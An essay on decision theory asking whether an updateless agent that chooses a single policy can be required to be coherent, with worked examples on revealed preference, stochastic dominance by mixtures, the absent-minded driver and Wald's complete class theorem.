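Nesov suggested that a demand for coherence would have to mean asking what the agent would choose if someone suddenly prohibited most of the policies after it had settled its preferences but just before it decided. Asking this for different sets of remaining policies gives us many choices to compare. Nesov objects that the agent never actually faces these smaller sets, and that if it did, it would have to update on which policies were left.

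If such a prohibition could happen, the agent might be able to observe it. The agent would see the announcement "option C is no longer available" before acting, just as it might see how a coin lands. An updateless agent's policy should therefore already specify what to do after this announcement. The apparent second decision is then part of the first, and we can't assume that the agent's choices before and after the prohibition will cohere in the usual way.

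Here is a constructed case in which they don't. A fair coin determines which menu an agent gets. On heads it can choose A or B, and on tails it can choose A, B or C. A is worth 10, B is worth 9 and C is worth 0. On tails, a predictor adds 100 to whatever the agent gets if the agent would have taken B on heads. There are six policies.

| On heads, from {A, B} | On tails, from {A, B, C} | Prior expected utility |
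|---|---|---|
| A | A | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 |
| A | B | ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5 |
| A | C | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |
| B | A | ½ × 9 + ½ × 110 = 59.5 |
| B | B | ½ × 9 + ½ × 109 = 59 |
| B | C | ½ × 9 + ½ × 100 = 54.5 |

The best policy takes B from the small menu and A from the large one. An updateful agent takes A both times, because A is worth more than B once it knows how the coin landed, so it averages only 10. The best policy would still do better with a smaller bonus, since with a bonus of b it is worth 9.5 + b/2, which is more than 10 whenever b is above 1. With the original bonus, the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time. If it judges the agent correctly with probability r, taking B on heads and A on tails is worth 9.5 + 50r, while always taking A is worth 60 − 50r, so the first policy is better if r is above 0.505.

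The agent takes A when A, B and C are available, but takes only B when only A and B are. This violates the weak axiom. Border uses the same pattern as his example of choices that no preference relation can explain. A relation that explains the choice of A from the larger menu must rank A at least as high as B. But then A should also be acceptable from the smaller menu, where the agent takes only B.

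Yet this agent maximises expected utility. It has a consistent ranking of policies, though not of A, B and C by themselves. If we remove its favourite policy, it takes the one worth 59, and if we remove that too, it takes the one worth 54.5. It always takes the highest-ranked policy available, so its answers to Nesov's question are coherent. It appears incoherent when we look at its choices from the two menus the coin can give it. Without the predictor, the best policy would take A from both menus, and the agent would no longer appear incoherent.

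If the agent might see one of the six policies being crossed out, we have to include that observation in a larger policy, and a predictor could reward the agent for what it would do after seeing it. Ranking these larger policies raises Nesov's question again, and we can repeat the process indefinitely. At each stage, either the agent's policy already covers the prohibition or the prohibition is purely hypothetical. But if a prohibition takes the agent by surprise, the agent has to make a second decision and no longer fits the premise that it faces only one situation.

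Some agents have no settled ranking for the test to reveal. For example, someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one. If we remove the large slice, she will take the small one. Her choices break the weak axiom even though no predictor is involved, because how she rates a slice depends on what else is on the plate. If she chooses only once, from one plate, she can still choose, and nobody could detect this dependence from her choice.

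### Redescribing the outcomes

Two choices that look inconsistent may look consistent once we describe the options more fully. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura retell two of his examples.

In one example, a dinner guest can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one, so her choices follow the same pattern as those in the constructed case. In the other example, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about his host from the larger menu. Bossert and Suzumura point out that he cares about the difference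 between having tea at a place where people use cocaine and having tea at a place he presumes is free of it. Once we treat these as different outcomes, his preferences can explain both choices.

A new description of the options is informative only if it picks out a difference the agent cares about. Otherwise the same move would excuse any choices, including those of someone who took B from the small menu for no reason. The tea example meets this condition easily, since the two teas are different experiences. In the constructed case, we could call "B from the small menu" and "B from the large menu" different options, and likewise for A. No option would then occur in both menus, so the choices couldn't conflict. But the agent gets exactly 9 on heads if it takes B, and nothing else about the heads world is better as a result. The advantage is the extra 100 on tails, and by then the agent knows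 it is not in the tails world.

Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the apple as a single option and add a list of choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the only apple. A preference then has to explain only the person's choices among the options the norm permits. If we add "don't take A when the menu is just A and B" to the agent's norms, an ordinary ranking of A over B over C explains both of its choices. But Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where the norms come from. In the apple example, we can state the rule of manners without looking at what the guest did. Here the norm would only record the result of the agent's own calculation, and we could make any behaviour fit by forbidding everything an agent didn't choose.

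To give the agent's reason, we have to describe its whole policy. Its best policy yields 9 on heads and 110 on tails, while always taking A yields 10 either way. Under this description there is no inconsistency to explain. But the agent also makes only one choice, from a single menu of six policies, which brings us back to Nesov's claim that this choice has nothing to be coherent with.

### Coherence between preferences

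The most direct reply to Nesov is that coherence is a requirement on preferences, not choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's whole ranking of lotteries at one moment, and an agent that makes one decision may still have such a ranking. If coherence is a relation between preferences, the premise that it needs choices in several situations is false.

Whether this reply works depends partly on what preferences are. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) opposes the view that they are just patterns in what an agent chooses. If that view were right, an agent that chooses once would have hardly any preferences. We could say that it doesn't prefer any other policy to the one it took, but there would be no fact about how it ranks the rest, and Nesov's argument would succeed. Border is more sympathetic to inferring preferences from choices. He puts the burden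 of proof on anyone who denies that people have preferences or that they choose by them. But he also treats preference as a real feeling that may be missing for some pairs of options.

Preferences are probably more than patterns in choice. A guest who picks up the cup labelled "tea" may want tea, or she may want coffee and think that someone has mixed up the labels. Her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so we can't tell which drink she wants from the choice alone. The distinction between preference and choice is even clearer for some updateless agents. A UDT 1.1 agent that calculates the expected utility of all 1,024 of its policies has ranked every one of them, although it will carry out only one. But it has this ranking because its designer gave it a utility function, so we can't use the ranking to show that an agent ought to have a utility function. An agent could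 also search for a policy that no other policy beats and stop there, without ranking the rest.

If preferences are more than patterns in choice, we still need a reason why the ones an agent never acts on should fit together, since an agent loses money in a money pump by acting on its preferences. Gustafsson's view that being rational should not depend on luck would supply a reason. The agent whose preferences run in a circle through A, B and C, but which prefers D to all of them, avoids trouble only because D is available. Nesov could answer that a menu without D isn't among the situations this agent could face. But if the agent's designers could have put it in a world without D, the claim that it was lucky has some merit.

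Even if we grant this, it gets us only part of the way to expected utility. Suppose we require an agent's preferences to leave it an acceptable option in every finite menu from which it might have had to make a single choice. Its preferences must then be acyclic, because a menu containing only the options in a cycle would have no acceptable option. But they can still be incomplete and violate independence. The guest who prefers coffee to tea, but prefers "tea on heads, cocoa on tails" to "coffee on heads, cocoa on tails", has an acceptable option in both the menu of the two drinks and the menu of the two policies. To fault her, we have to explain why her ranking of the drinks should determine her ranking of the policies.

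## Treating policies as lotteries

The guest's ranking of drinks can bear on her ranking of policies if we treat both drinks and policies as lotteries. A sure cup of coffee is a lottery with one outcome. The prior makes each policy a lottery too, so we can rank drinks and policies in a single list and ask what independence requires of that ranking.

### From a policy to a lottery

To find a policy's lottery, we go through the possible worlds and note which outcome the policy leads to in each. The probability of an outcome o under a policy π is then

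P(o | π) = Σ P(w)

where the sum runs over the worlds w in which π leads to o. The café has two worlds, each with probability ½, and its four policies give four lotteries.

| On heads | On tails | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | Tea for certain |
| Tea | Cocoa | Tea ½, cocoa ½ |
| Coffee | Tea | Coffee ½, tea ½ |
| Coffee | Cocoa | Coffee ½, cocoa ½ |

The same method works for problems with predictors. In counterfactual mugging, paying becomes an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and refusing becomes $0 for certain. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the policy affects how likely the agent is to see the million, so we describe the worlds by whether the predictor gets the agent right. That has probability 0.99 whatever the policy, so the policies share a prior and differ only in their outcomes. Always taking both boxes yields $1,000 if the predictor is right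 and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there yields $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and $1,000 if it is wrong.

A lottery leaves out which world each outcome comes from. If the owner offered tea or coffee on both sides of the coin, "coffee on heads, tea on tails" and "tea on heads, coffee on tails" would be different policies with the same lottery. An agent that ranks policies by their lotteries has to be indifferent between them. If the guest prefers one, perhaps because the owner turns the heating off on heads and she wants coffee when it's cold, we have to include the temperature in the outcomes, and the two policies then have different lotteries.

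### What the theorem needs

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a ranking of a set of lotteries that includes every mixture of its members. The café's policies don't form such a set, because their lotteries contain only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1. We measured the guest's utility for coffee by comparing a sure coffee with a ¾ chance of cocoa and tea otherwise, and no policy gives her either of those. So treating the policies as lotteries isn't enough to conclude from the theorem that the agent should maximise expected utility.

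A participant in the discussion between Garrabrant and Nesov made this point about updateless agents in general. The prior fixes the probabilities, and the choice of policy determines only the outcomes. Deriving expected utility would also require the agent's preferences to cohere across lotteries with other probabilities. The participant could not see why rationality should demand this of an agent whose prior never changes.

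A fixed prior isn't an obstacle by itself. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from preferences over plans that assign an outcome to each state of the world, and he kept the states fixed. But he needed the agent to rank every such plan, and he needed enough states that the agent could divide them as finely as it liked. More coin flips would partly meet these requirements for the guest. If she also saw two extra flips that affected nothing else, she could ask for tea on heads, and for cocoa on tails unless both extra flips came up heads, in which case she would have tea. This policy gives her cocoa with probability ½ × ¾ = ⅜ and tea otherwise, which is the lottery we found to be as good for her as "coffee on heads, tea on tails". So a longer menu of policies can contain the comparisons that determine her utilities. But she still chooses from it only once,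 and she can do that without ranking all the policies below her first choice.

### Separability

Even the four original policies are enough to state part of independence. Two of them give the guest cocoa on tails and differ only in whether she gets tea or coffee on heads. The other two give her tea on tails and differ in the same way on heads. Separability requires her to prefer the same drink on heads in both pairs. Likewise, she must prefer the same drink on tails whether she gets tea or coffee on heads.

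There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, and eight of them are separable. If the guest prefers coffee to tea on heads and cocoa to tea on tails, the policy "coffee on heads, cocoa on tails" has to come first and "tea either way" last, while the other two can come in either order. Each of the other three combinations of preferences on heads and tails also allows two rankings. With suitable utilities for the three drinks, expected utility can produce all eight rankings, so the only requirement expected utility adds to an ordinary ranking here is separability.

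Each policy comes first in two of the eight, so the guest's top choice can't show that her ranking isn't separable. Suppose she ranks the policies like this:

1. Coffee on heads, cocoa on tails
2. Tea either way
3. Tea on heads, cocoa on tails
4. Coffee on heads, tea on tails

She likes tea, but not when the coin could have brought her something better. She prefers coffee on heads if she is getting cocoa on tails, but tea on heads if she is getting tea on tails. This breaks separability, yet she orders the same thing as the original guest. They would order differently if, for example, the owner ran out of cocoa before she chose, since she would then take tea either way and the original guest would have coffee on heads. We could also treat "tea after missing something better" as a separate outcome from ordinary tea, and her ranking would then fit expected utility.

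Separability is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2024) states the principle as the requirement that a person who would choose the same plan whether or not some event happens must also choose that plan without knowing whether it happens. This version depends on what the person would choose if she knew. An updateless agent doesn't rank its policies again when it learns something, so it is better to state the requirement for such an agent using only the prior ranking, as separability does. The difference matters for the guest with the ranking above, who can't tell us before the flip which drink she wants on heads until we tell her what she is getting on tails. An agent's prior ranking determines what it wants in one branch, regardless of what it gets in the others, only if its preferences are separable.

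### Counterfactual mugging and the shared lottery

Another participant in the discussion thought that anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging violates independence. Let P be paying $50, let N be paying nothing, and let M be "receive $1 million if you would have paid, and nothing otherwise". N alone is better than P alone, but an agent that pays seems to prefer an even mixture of P and M to an even mixture of N and M. This would violate independence, because mixing the same M into both options should not reverse the preference.

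The participant also identified the mistake, which is that M is not the same on both sides. M is worth $1 million to an agent that pays and nothing to one that refuses, so it isn't a lottery until we know the policy. Independence applies only when the third lottery is the same on both sides. To see what independence requires here, we can list all four combinations of the outcomes on tails and heads, again letting utility equal dollars.

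| On tails | On heads | Expected utility | Can the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $50 | Gain $1 million | 499,975 | Yes, by paying |
| Lose nothing | Gain $1 million | 500,000 | No |
| Lose $50 | Gain nothing | −25 | No |
| Lose nothing | Gain nothing | 0 | Yes, by refusing |

Independence applies to pairs of rows that have the same outcome on heads. If an agent would rather keep $50, independence requires it to rank the second row above the first and the fourth above the third. An expected utility maximiser ranks them this way and still pays, because the second row, the best of the four, isn't available. Omega's prediction links what happens on heads to what the agent does on tails, so the agent can choose only between the first and last rows.

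In the café, each action produces an outcome only on its own side of the coin, so it doesn't matter whether we apply separability to actions or to outcomes. It matters in counterfactual mugging, because the value of the action the agent takes on tails depends on what that action leads to on heads. The agent's ranking of outcomes is still separable, so this case is not a counterexample to independence, and an agent can be updateless and satisfy the axiom. The example doesn't affect Garrabrant's claim, which was that the argument for the axiom depends on updating.

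### A single choice that expected utility can't explain

So far, treating policies as lotteries has not given us any way to find fault with a single choice. The guest's top choice fits expected utility whichever policy it is, because we know nothing about how much she likes each drink. We know more when the outcomes are sums of money and the agent prefers more money to less. Suppose an updateless agent will see one signal and can respond to it in three ways. It has three policies, and its prior turns them into these lotteries:

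- q: $4 for certain.
- r: an even chance of $0 or $10.
- p: a 30% chance of $0, a 50% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $10.

The agent strictly prefers p to q and r, and picks it. To test whether it could be maximising expected utility, let the utility of $0 be 0 and the utility of $10 be 1. If the agent prefers more money to less, $4 has some utility a between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are then a for q, 0.5 for r, and 0.5a + 0.2 for p. For p to be better than both q and r, a must be below 0.4 and also above 0.6. This is impossible, so no utility function that increases with money makes p the best choice.

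This is consistent with the earlier result that a single choice of policy always maximises some utility function, because that result let us give each policy any utility we liked. Here the three lotteries share their outcomes, so a single number, a, determines how p compares with both rivals. The argument also depends on the assumption that the agent prefers more money to less. If it preferred less, with utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for $0, $4 and $10, p would have an expected utility of 0.55 and the others 0.5 each.

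We can reach the same conclusion from independence without calculating any utilities. The agent prefers p to q. If we mix both with p in equal parts, independence says that it prefers p to an even mixture of p and q, since mixing p with itself leaves it unchanged. The agent also prefers p to r. If we mix both with q in equal parts, independence says that it prefers an even mixture of p and q to an even mixture of r and q. By transitivity, it prefers p to the even mixture of q and r. But that mixture is a better way of getting money, as these figures show:

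| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $4 | Chance of $10 | Chance of at least $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| r | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| p | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Even mixture of q and r | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The mixture differs from p only in moving a 5% chance from $0 to $10, so it stochastically dominates p. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that much or more, and for some amount a higher chance. Neither q nor r dominates p, since q gives no chance of $10 and r gives a lower chance than p of getting at least $4.

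Few people would object to a rule against choosing a lottery when an available one dominates it. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that the best-known rivals of expected utility all satisfy this requirement, and its author knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice, in philosophy or economics, that violates it. But choosing p doesn't violate the requirement, because the mixture isn't one of the three options.

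An agent that follows one of those rivals, rank-dependent utility, can choose p. This theory applies a weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, instead of using the chance itself. Suppose an agent gives $0, $4 and $10 utilities of 0, ½ and 1. The value of a lottery is then half the weight of its chance of at least $4, plus half the weight of its chance of $10. Let chances of 20%, 50% and 70% have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, with certainty weighted 1 and impossibility 0. The lotteries q and r are each worth 0.5, and p is worth ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55. Because the weights rise with the chances, the agent never prefers a lottery to one that dominates it. Its preferences over lotteries can also be complete, transitive and continuous, but the single choice of p is enough to show that they violate independence.

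The choice is harder to defend if the agent can toss a coin that affects nothing else. The agent can then adopt the policy "Do what leads to q on heads and what leads to r on tails", which yields the mixture. The rank-dependent agent prefers this policy to p, as does anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, so we can fault the agent for picking p without assuming independence. But whether the agent has such a coin depends on the problem. A predictor might refuse to deal with agents that randomise, and then the coin-tossing policy would not yield the mixture.

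### Mixtures and convex sets

The example illustrates a general result from Cheng and Börgers's *Dominance and Optimality* (2023). When an agent chooses from a finite menu of lotteries over money, a lottery is the single best choice for some utility function that never decreases with money if and only if no mixture of the other lotteries does at least as well under every such function. So if we know only that the agent doesn't prefer less money to more, a strict preference for one option over all the others contradicts expected utility exactly when some mixture of the others is at least as good under every such function.

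Such a mixture means that the chosen lottery can't be the unique best choice under any utility function. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of the lotteries in it. If that average is at least as high as the expected utility of the chosen lottery, then at least one lottery in the mixture also has an expected utility at least that high.

The other direction uses geometry. For each possible utility function, plot a point whose horizontal coordinate is q's lead over p in expected utility and whose vertical coordinate is r's lead over p. In the example, these are

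(0.5a − 0.2, 0.3 − 0.5a)

As a goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a straight line from (−0.2, 0.3) to (0.3, −0.2). For p to be at least as good as both rivals, some point on the line would need to have no positive coordinate, and so lie in the lower left quarter of the graph. No point does, because the two coordinates always add up to 0.1. The average lead of q and r over p is therefore 0.05 whatever the value of a. This average is the lead of their even mixture over p, so the even mixture dominates p.

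With more outcomes, the utility functions give a larger set of points, but the set is still convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because the average of two utility functions that never decrease with money also never decreases, and its expected utilities are the averages of theirs. If the set misses the region in which no rival has a lead, a flat boundary fits between the two. The direction of this boundary gives a weight to each rival, and none of the weights is negative. Scaled so that they add up to 1, they are the proportions of a mixture that does at least as well as the chosen lottery under every utility function in the set. (The version for a single best choice also has to deal with ties, and uses a slightly smaller region.)

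Cheng and Börgers take this construction of the mixture from a 1975 paper by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who had already studied dominance by mixtures under the name "convex stochastic dominance". *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (1974) covers cases like that of p, q and r, where only a few outcomes are possible, and *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* (1974) covers outcomes that vary continuously. The complete class theorem, which concerns the parts of a single policy, uses similar geometry.

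The more we know about what an agent wants, the more choices we can rule out. Suppose we also know that each extra dollar adds no more to its utility than the one before. Its utility for $5 is then at least halfway between its utilities for $0 and $10, so if it maximises expected utility, it can't prefer r to a guaranteed $6. We can rule out r here without a mixture, but under the same assumption we sometimes need one. Cheng and Börgers cite a real stock portfolio that no single alternative dominates for investors of this kind, although a combination does.

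Dominance by a mixture also lets us translate an inconsistency between two choices into a fault in one policy. Suppose the agent chooses between p and q if a fair coin lands heads, and between p and r if it lands tails. If it would take p each time, neither choice looks wrong by itself, since neither q nor r alone dominates p. But no utility function explains both choices, for the same reason as before. The policy of taking p either way yields p overall, while the policy of taking q on heads and r on tails yields the even mixture of q and r. The second policy is also available to the agent, and it stochastically dominates the first.

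Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proves a general theorem of this sort. He considers a choice function, which specifies what an agent would choose from each of a range of menus, and shows that it is either consistent with expected utility or dominated in advance for some prior. In the example, that prior is the fair coin that selects the menu. The qualifier "for some prior" matters for Nesov's argument because an updateless agent has only one prior, and its choices from different menus may look inconsistent without being dominated under that prior.

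The agent also doesn't need to satisfy independence to avoid the dominated policy in this example. The rank-dependent agent prefers p to q and p to r when it considers each pair alone. If it ranks whole policies instead, it won't choose p for both results of the coin, because its rule respects stochastic dominance and a dominating policy is available. An updateful agent with the same weights would take p after either result.

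### The absent-minded driver

In these examples, the agent mixes policies by tossing one coin to select a whole policy. An agent that tosses a coin each time it acts can end up with a different set of lotteries. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Milano and Perea trace to Piccione and Rubinstein in 1997. To get home, a driver must leave the motorway at the second of two exits. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a frightening road, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1.

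The driver can make only one observation, "there is an exit", so he has two policies that don't involve chance. If he always leaves, he turns off at the first exit, onto the frightening road, and gets 0. If he always continues, he reaches the motel and gets 1. Tossing a coin before setting off to choose between these policies doesn't help, because the coin fixes what he will do at every exit. His lottery then contains only the frightening road and the motel, so its expected utility is at most 1.

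Suppose instead that he uses a chance device at each exit and continues with probability π. He reaches home if he continues at the first exit and leaves at the second, which has probability π(1 − π). He reaches the motel with probability π². His expected utility is therefore

4π(1 − π) + π² = 4π − 3π²

His expected utility is highest, at 4/3, when π = ⅔. He then has a ⅓ chance of the frightening road, a 2/9 chance of getting home and a 4/9 chance of the motel. No mixture of the two fixed policies can match this lottery, because neither policy gets him home. To get home he has to act differently at two exits that look the same to him, and he can only do this by randomizing separately at each one.

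The lotteries he can get by randomising at the exits also don't include every mixture of one another. Mixing the lotteries for π = 0 and π = 1 equally gives an even chance of the frightening road and the motel. He can't get this mixture, because a ½ chance of leaving at the first exit requires π = ½, which gives him only a ¼ chance of reaching the motel. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the set of lotteries it covers to be closed under mixing, and his set isn't, even if we count every value of π as a policy.

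The best plan may look less attractive once he sees an exit. If he plans to continue with probability ⅔, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on ⅔ of them, so it seems reasonable for him to give probability 0.6 to being at the first. Leaving is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Milano and Perea say that leaving now looks better than continuing, which is true if continuing means passing both exits, worth 1. But if he changes only his present action and would still follow the plan at the other exit, continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

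Milano and Perea prefer a different way of updating, in which the driver is also unsure what time it is, and they conclude that he should continue with probability about 0.53. Calculated from the prior, that plan is worth about 1.28, slightly less than the 4/3 he would get by continuing with probability ⅔. An updateless driver ranks plans by the prior, so he continues with probability ⅔.

An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and faces no copies or predictors, can get the same lotteries by randomising at each step as by using chance to select a whole policy. With copies, randomising separately can do worse. In Dai's example, each of two copies receives $10 only if their answers differ. If each copy tosses its own fair coin, their answers differ half the time and each receives $5 on average. If one coin selects between the policies "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for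 2", and both copies follow the result, each receives $10 for certain.

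## Coherence between the parts of one policy

A single policy contains many actions, which can fit together well or badly. In Dai's case of the two copies, "A" is a sensible answer for either copy, but if both give it, neither gets any money. So the coherence that Nesov could not find between choices might exist between the actions within a policy.

### One budget, many purchases

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a simple example. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million. He wants to save as many lives as he can, counts every life equally, and doesn't care about money for its own sake. His options include:

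- training the nurses in hygiene, which costs $10,000 and saves 100 lives on average
- a dialysis machine, which costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives
- a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, which costs $1 million and saves 1 life

Suppose Robert's plan pays for the transplant but not for the machine. If he cancelled the transplant and bought the machine, he would save two more lives and still have $900,000 to spend. His mistake is to pay $1 million to save one life while refusing to pay about $33,000 per life to save others. Neither decision looks wrong by itself, since a richer hospital should pay for the transplant and a much poorer one might have to do without the machine. If Robert can't save more lives by moving money around, he behaves as if each life had the same price. He might, for example, take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option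 that costs more.

The rule holds only for options that are small compared with Robert's budget. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but he can't afford it. He also doesn't need to have a price in mind. If no option costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000.

Robert's plan can be worse than another even if he doesn't count all lives equally. Suppose that in one department he gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children, and in another he gives up saving 2 children to save 4 old people. If he reversed both decisions, he would save the same number of children and 4 more old people. His plan is therefore worse however he weighs children against old people, as long as he wants to save more of each.

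Robert can make all these mistakes in a budget that he signs once. The argument needs no series of trades and no second menu.

### Exchange rates between worlds

A policy can trade money between possible worlds in much the same way. Suppose Omega tosses a coin and, on tails, makes two separate requests, one for $300 and one for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $200 for each request that the agent would have granted. If utility equals dollars, the four policies have these results:

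| Policy | On heads | On tails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant both requests | 400 | −400 |
| Grant only the $300 request | 200 | −300 |
| Grant only the $100 request | 200 | −100 |
| Grant neither | 0 | 0 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Granting only the $100 request dominates granting only the $300 request, because it does as well on heads and better on tails. Yet each part of the dominated policy could be reasonable by itself. Paying $300 on tails for $200 on heads makes sense if heads has a weight above 0.6. Refusing to pay $100 on tails for the same reward makes sense if heads has a weight below ⅓, so no single weight justifies both choices.

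This partly answers Nesov, because we can find fault with the policy without asking what the agent would do in situations it doesn't cover. He could reply that we have only told the agent to take more of what it wants in each world, which needs no further principle of coherence. But even this requires the parts of the policy to share an exchange rate between worlds, and such a rate looks a lot like a prior.

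### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) proves a general result of this kind. A statistician has to choose a procedure for turning data into decisions. The procedure covers all the data she might see, so it is a policy. Its risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss if that state is the true one. A Bayes procedure minimises the weighted average of these risks for some set of weights on the states. Wald's main result is that, under "some weak conditions", for every procedure outside the Bayes class there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher in any state.

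*Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the finite case, which is the easiest to state. In this case, there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent can choose between policies at random. Here u_s(π) is the expected utility of policy π in state s, and w_s is the weight on that state. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

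- If π maximises Σ w_s u_s(π) for some weights that are all positive, no policy dominates π.
- If no policy dominates π, then π maximises Σ w_s u_s(π) for some weights.

The first part is easy to prove, because a dominating policy would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none. The second part needs randomisation. If there are two states, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in those states. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that the available points form a convex set because the agent can use a chance device, independent of the data, to choose between any two policies. If nothing dominates π, no available point lies in the region above and to the right of π. A straight line through π then separates this region from the available points, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

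Polson and Zantedeschi also describe a dominated policy that looks sensible. A forecaster sees some flips of a biased coin and uses the fraction of heads so far as her probability of heads on the next flip. Her penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. If every flip so far has come up heads, she gives tails a probability of zero. Such a run is possible for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so her expected penalty is infinite for all of them. It would be finite for every bias if she added half a head and half a tail to her count, so her responses to unbroken runs are enough to make the whole policy dominated.

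Outside the finite case, the theorem needs more conditions. Suppose an agent must name a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Naming half as much is always better, so every option is dominated. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, use this example to show that there may be no undominated procedures. They also point out that when the unknown quantity can be any real number, an undominated procedure need not be a Bayes procedure. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives one set of conditions under which the Bayes procedures are enough. The set of states must be compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints), the risk must vary continuously with the state, and the set of available risks must be closed from below, which rules out cases like the example above.

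### Demski's argument

Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, argues that the complete class theorem supports expected utility better than money pumps do. When we use a money pump, we criticise an agent for what it would do in hypothetical trades, and he sees no purely practical reason why real decisions should be consistent with thought experiments. With the theorem, we can help the agent by showing it a better policy that it could choose now. The argument therefore suits an agent that chooses only once.

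Demski first stated the theorem too strongly, claiming that every undominated policy is best for some weights that are all positive. A commenter, jessicata, gave a counterexample in which an agent announces a probability p of heads and loses p² on tails and (1 − p)² on heads. Announcing p = 0 is undominated, because no other announcement does as well on tails. But if heads has any positive weight, a slightly higher p is better. Demski accepted the correction but thought that his claim might still hold when there are finitely many actions. It does hold in the finite case above, where the boundary of the available points is made of straight edges, so a line that touches an undominated corner can tilt a little until both weights are positive. In jessicata's example the boundary is a curve, and the line that touches it at p = 0 can't tilt that way without crossing it.

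### Four policies in two states

Suppose there are two states and three policies, with these utilities:

- A: 10 in the first state, 0 in the second
- B: 0 in the first state, 10 in the second
- C: 4 in both

Let w be the weight on the first state. Then A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 4 for every w. At least one of A and B is always worth 5 or more, so no weights make C the best. Neither A nor B dominates C, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected value of 5 in each state, compared with 4 for C. As with the lottery p in the earlier example, we need a mixture to show what is wrong with choosing C.

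Suppose C is replaced with D, which gives 6 in both states. D is worth at least as much as A when w is at most 0.6, and at least as much as B when w is at least 0.4, so it is best for any w from 0.4 to 0.6. No mixture of A and B dominates D, because the mixture's utilities in the two states add up to 10 and D's add up to 12.

If the agent can't randomise, no available policy dominates C, even though C doesn't maximise expected utility under any weights. An agent that picks the policy with the best worst case will choose C, since the worst case is 4 for C and 0 for A and B. If it can toss a coin and evaluates the worst case by expected utility in each state, it will instead pick the even mixture of A and B, which also maximises expected utility at equal weights. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, makes the general point that agents who follow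 Wald's approach always choose as if they were maximising expected utility. This holds even if their preferences don't fit expected utility, and even if they follow Wald's own worst-case rule.

Committing to a plan in advance can make a trader's behaviour consistent with expected utility maximisation. Some traders dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and, if they know the price of an asset, may refuse to trade it over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that if everyone trades through limit orders, everything such a trader does could be explained as expected utility maximisation. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell if the price reaches a certain level, so it is a small policy that the trader sets before knowing the price.

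Duanmu and Roy's framework assumes that the risk of a mixture is the average of the risks of its parts, but a predictor can make this false. Suppose the predictor gives an agent nothing in either state if it expects the agent to toss a coin. The mixture of A and B then yields 0 in both states instead of 5, and C is undominated again, although no weights make it best. The available points no longer form a convex set, so the theorem doesn't apply. This exception matters because problems with predictors are the main reason to consider updateless agents. In the discussion below his essay, Demski mentions a broader doubt of Garrabrant's, that dominance arguments may not apply once we properly account for what an agent controls. Demski wasn't sure whether this made sense, but the predictor that punishes coin tossing is at least one clear instance.

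### Counterfactual mugging

If h is the weight on heads in counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 gained there outweighs the $100 lost on tails when

10,000h > 100(1 − h)

which means that h must be above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Below that, refusing is better. Neither policy dominates the other, so the theorem permits both. The updateful agent that has seen tails gives heads no weight, and its refusal is the best policy for that weight.

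This is usual after we remove the dominated policies. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes their removal as uncontroversial, but finds no consensus on how to choose among the rest. An updateless agent with a prior of ½ for heads should pay because of that prior, which the theorem doesn't supply.

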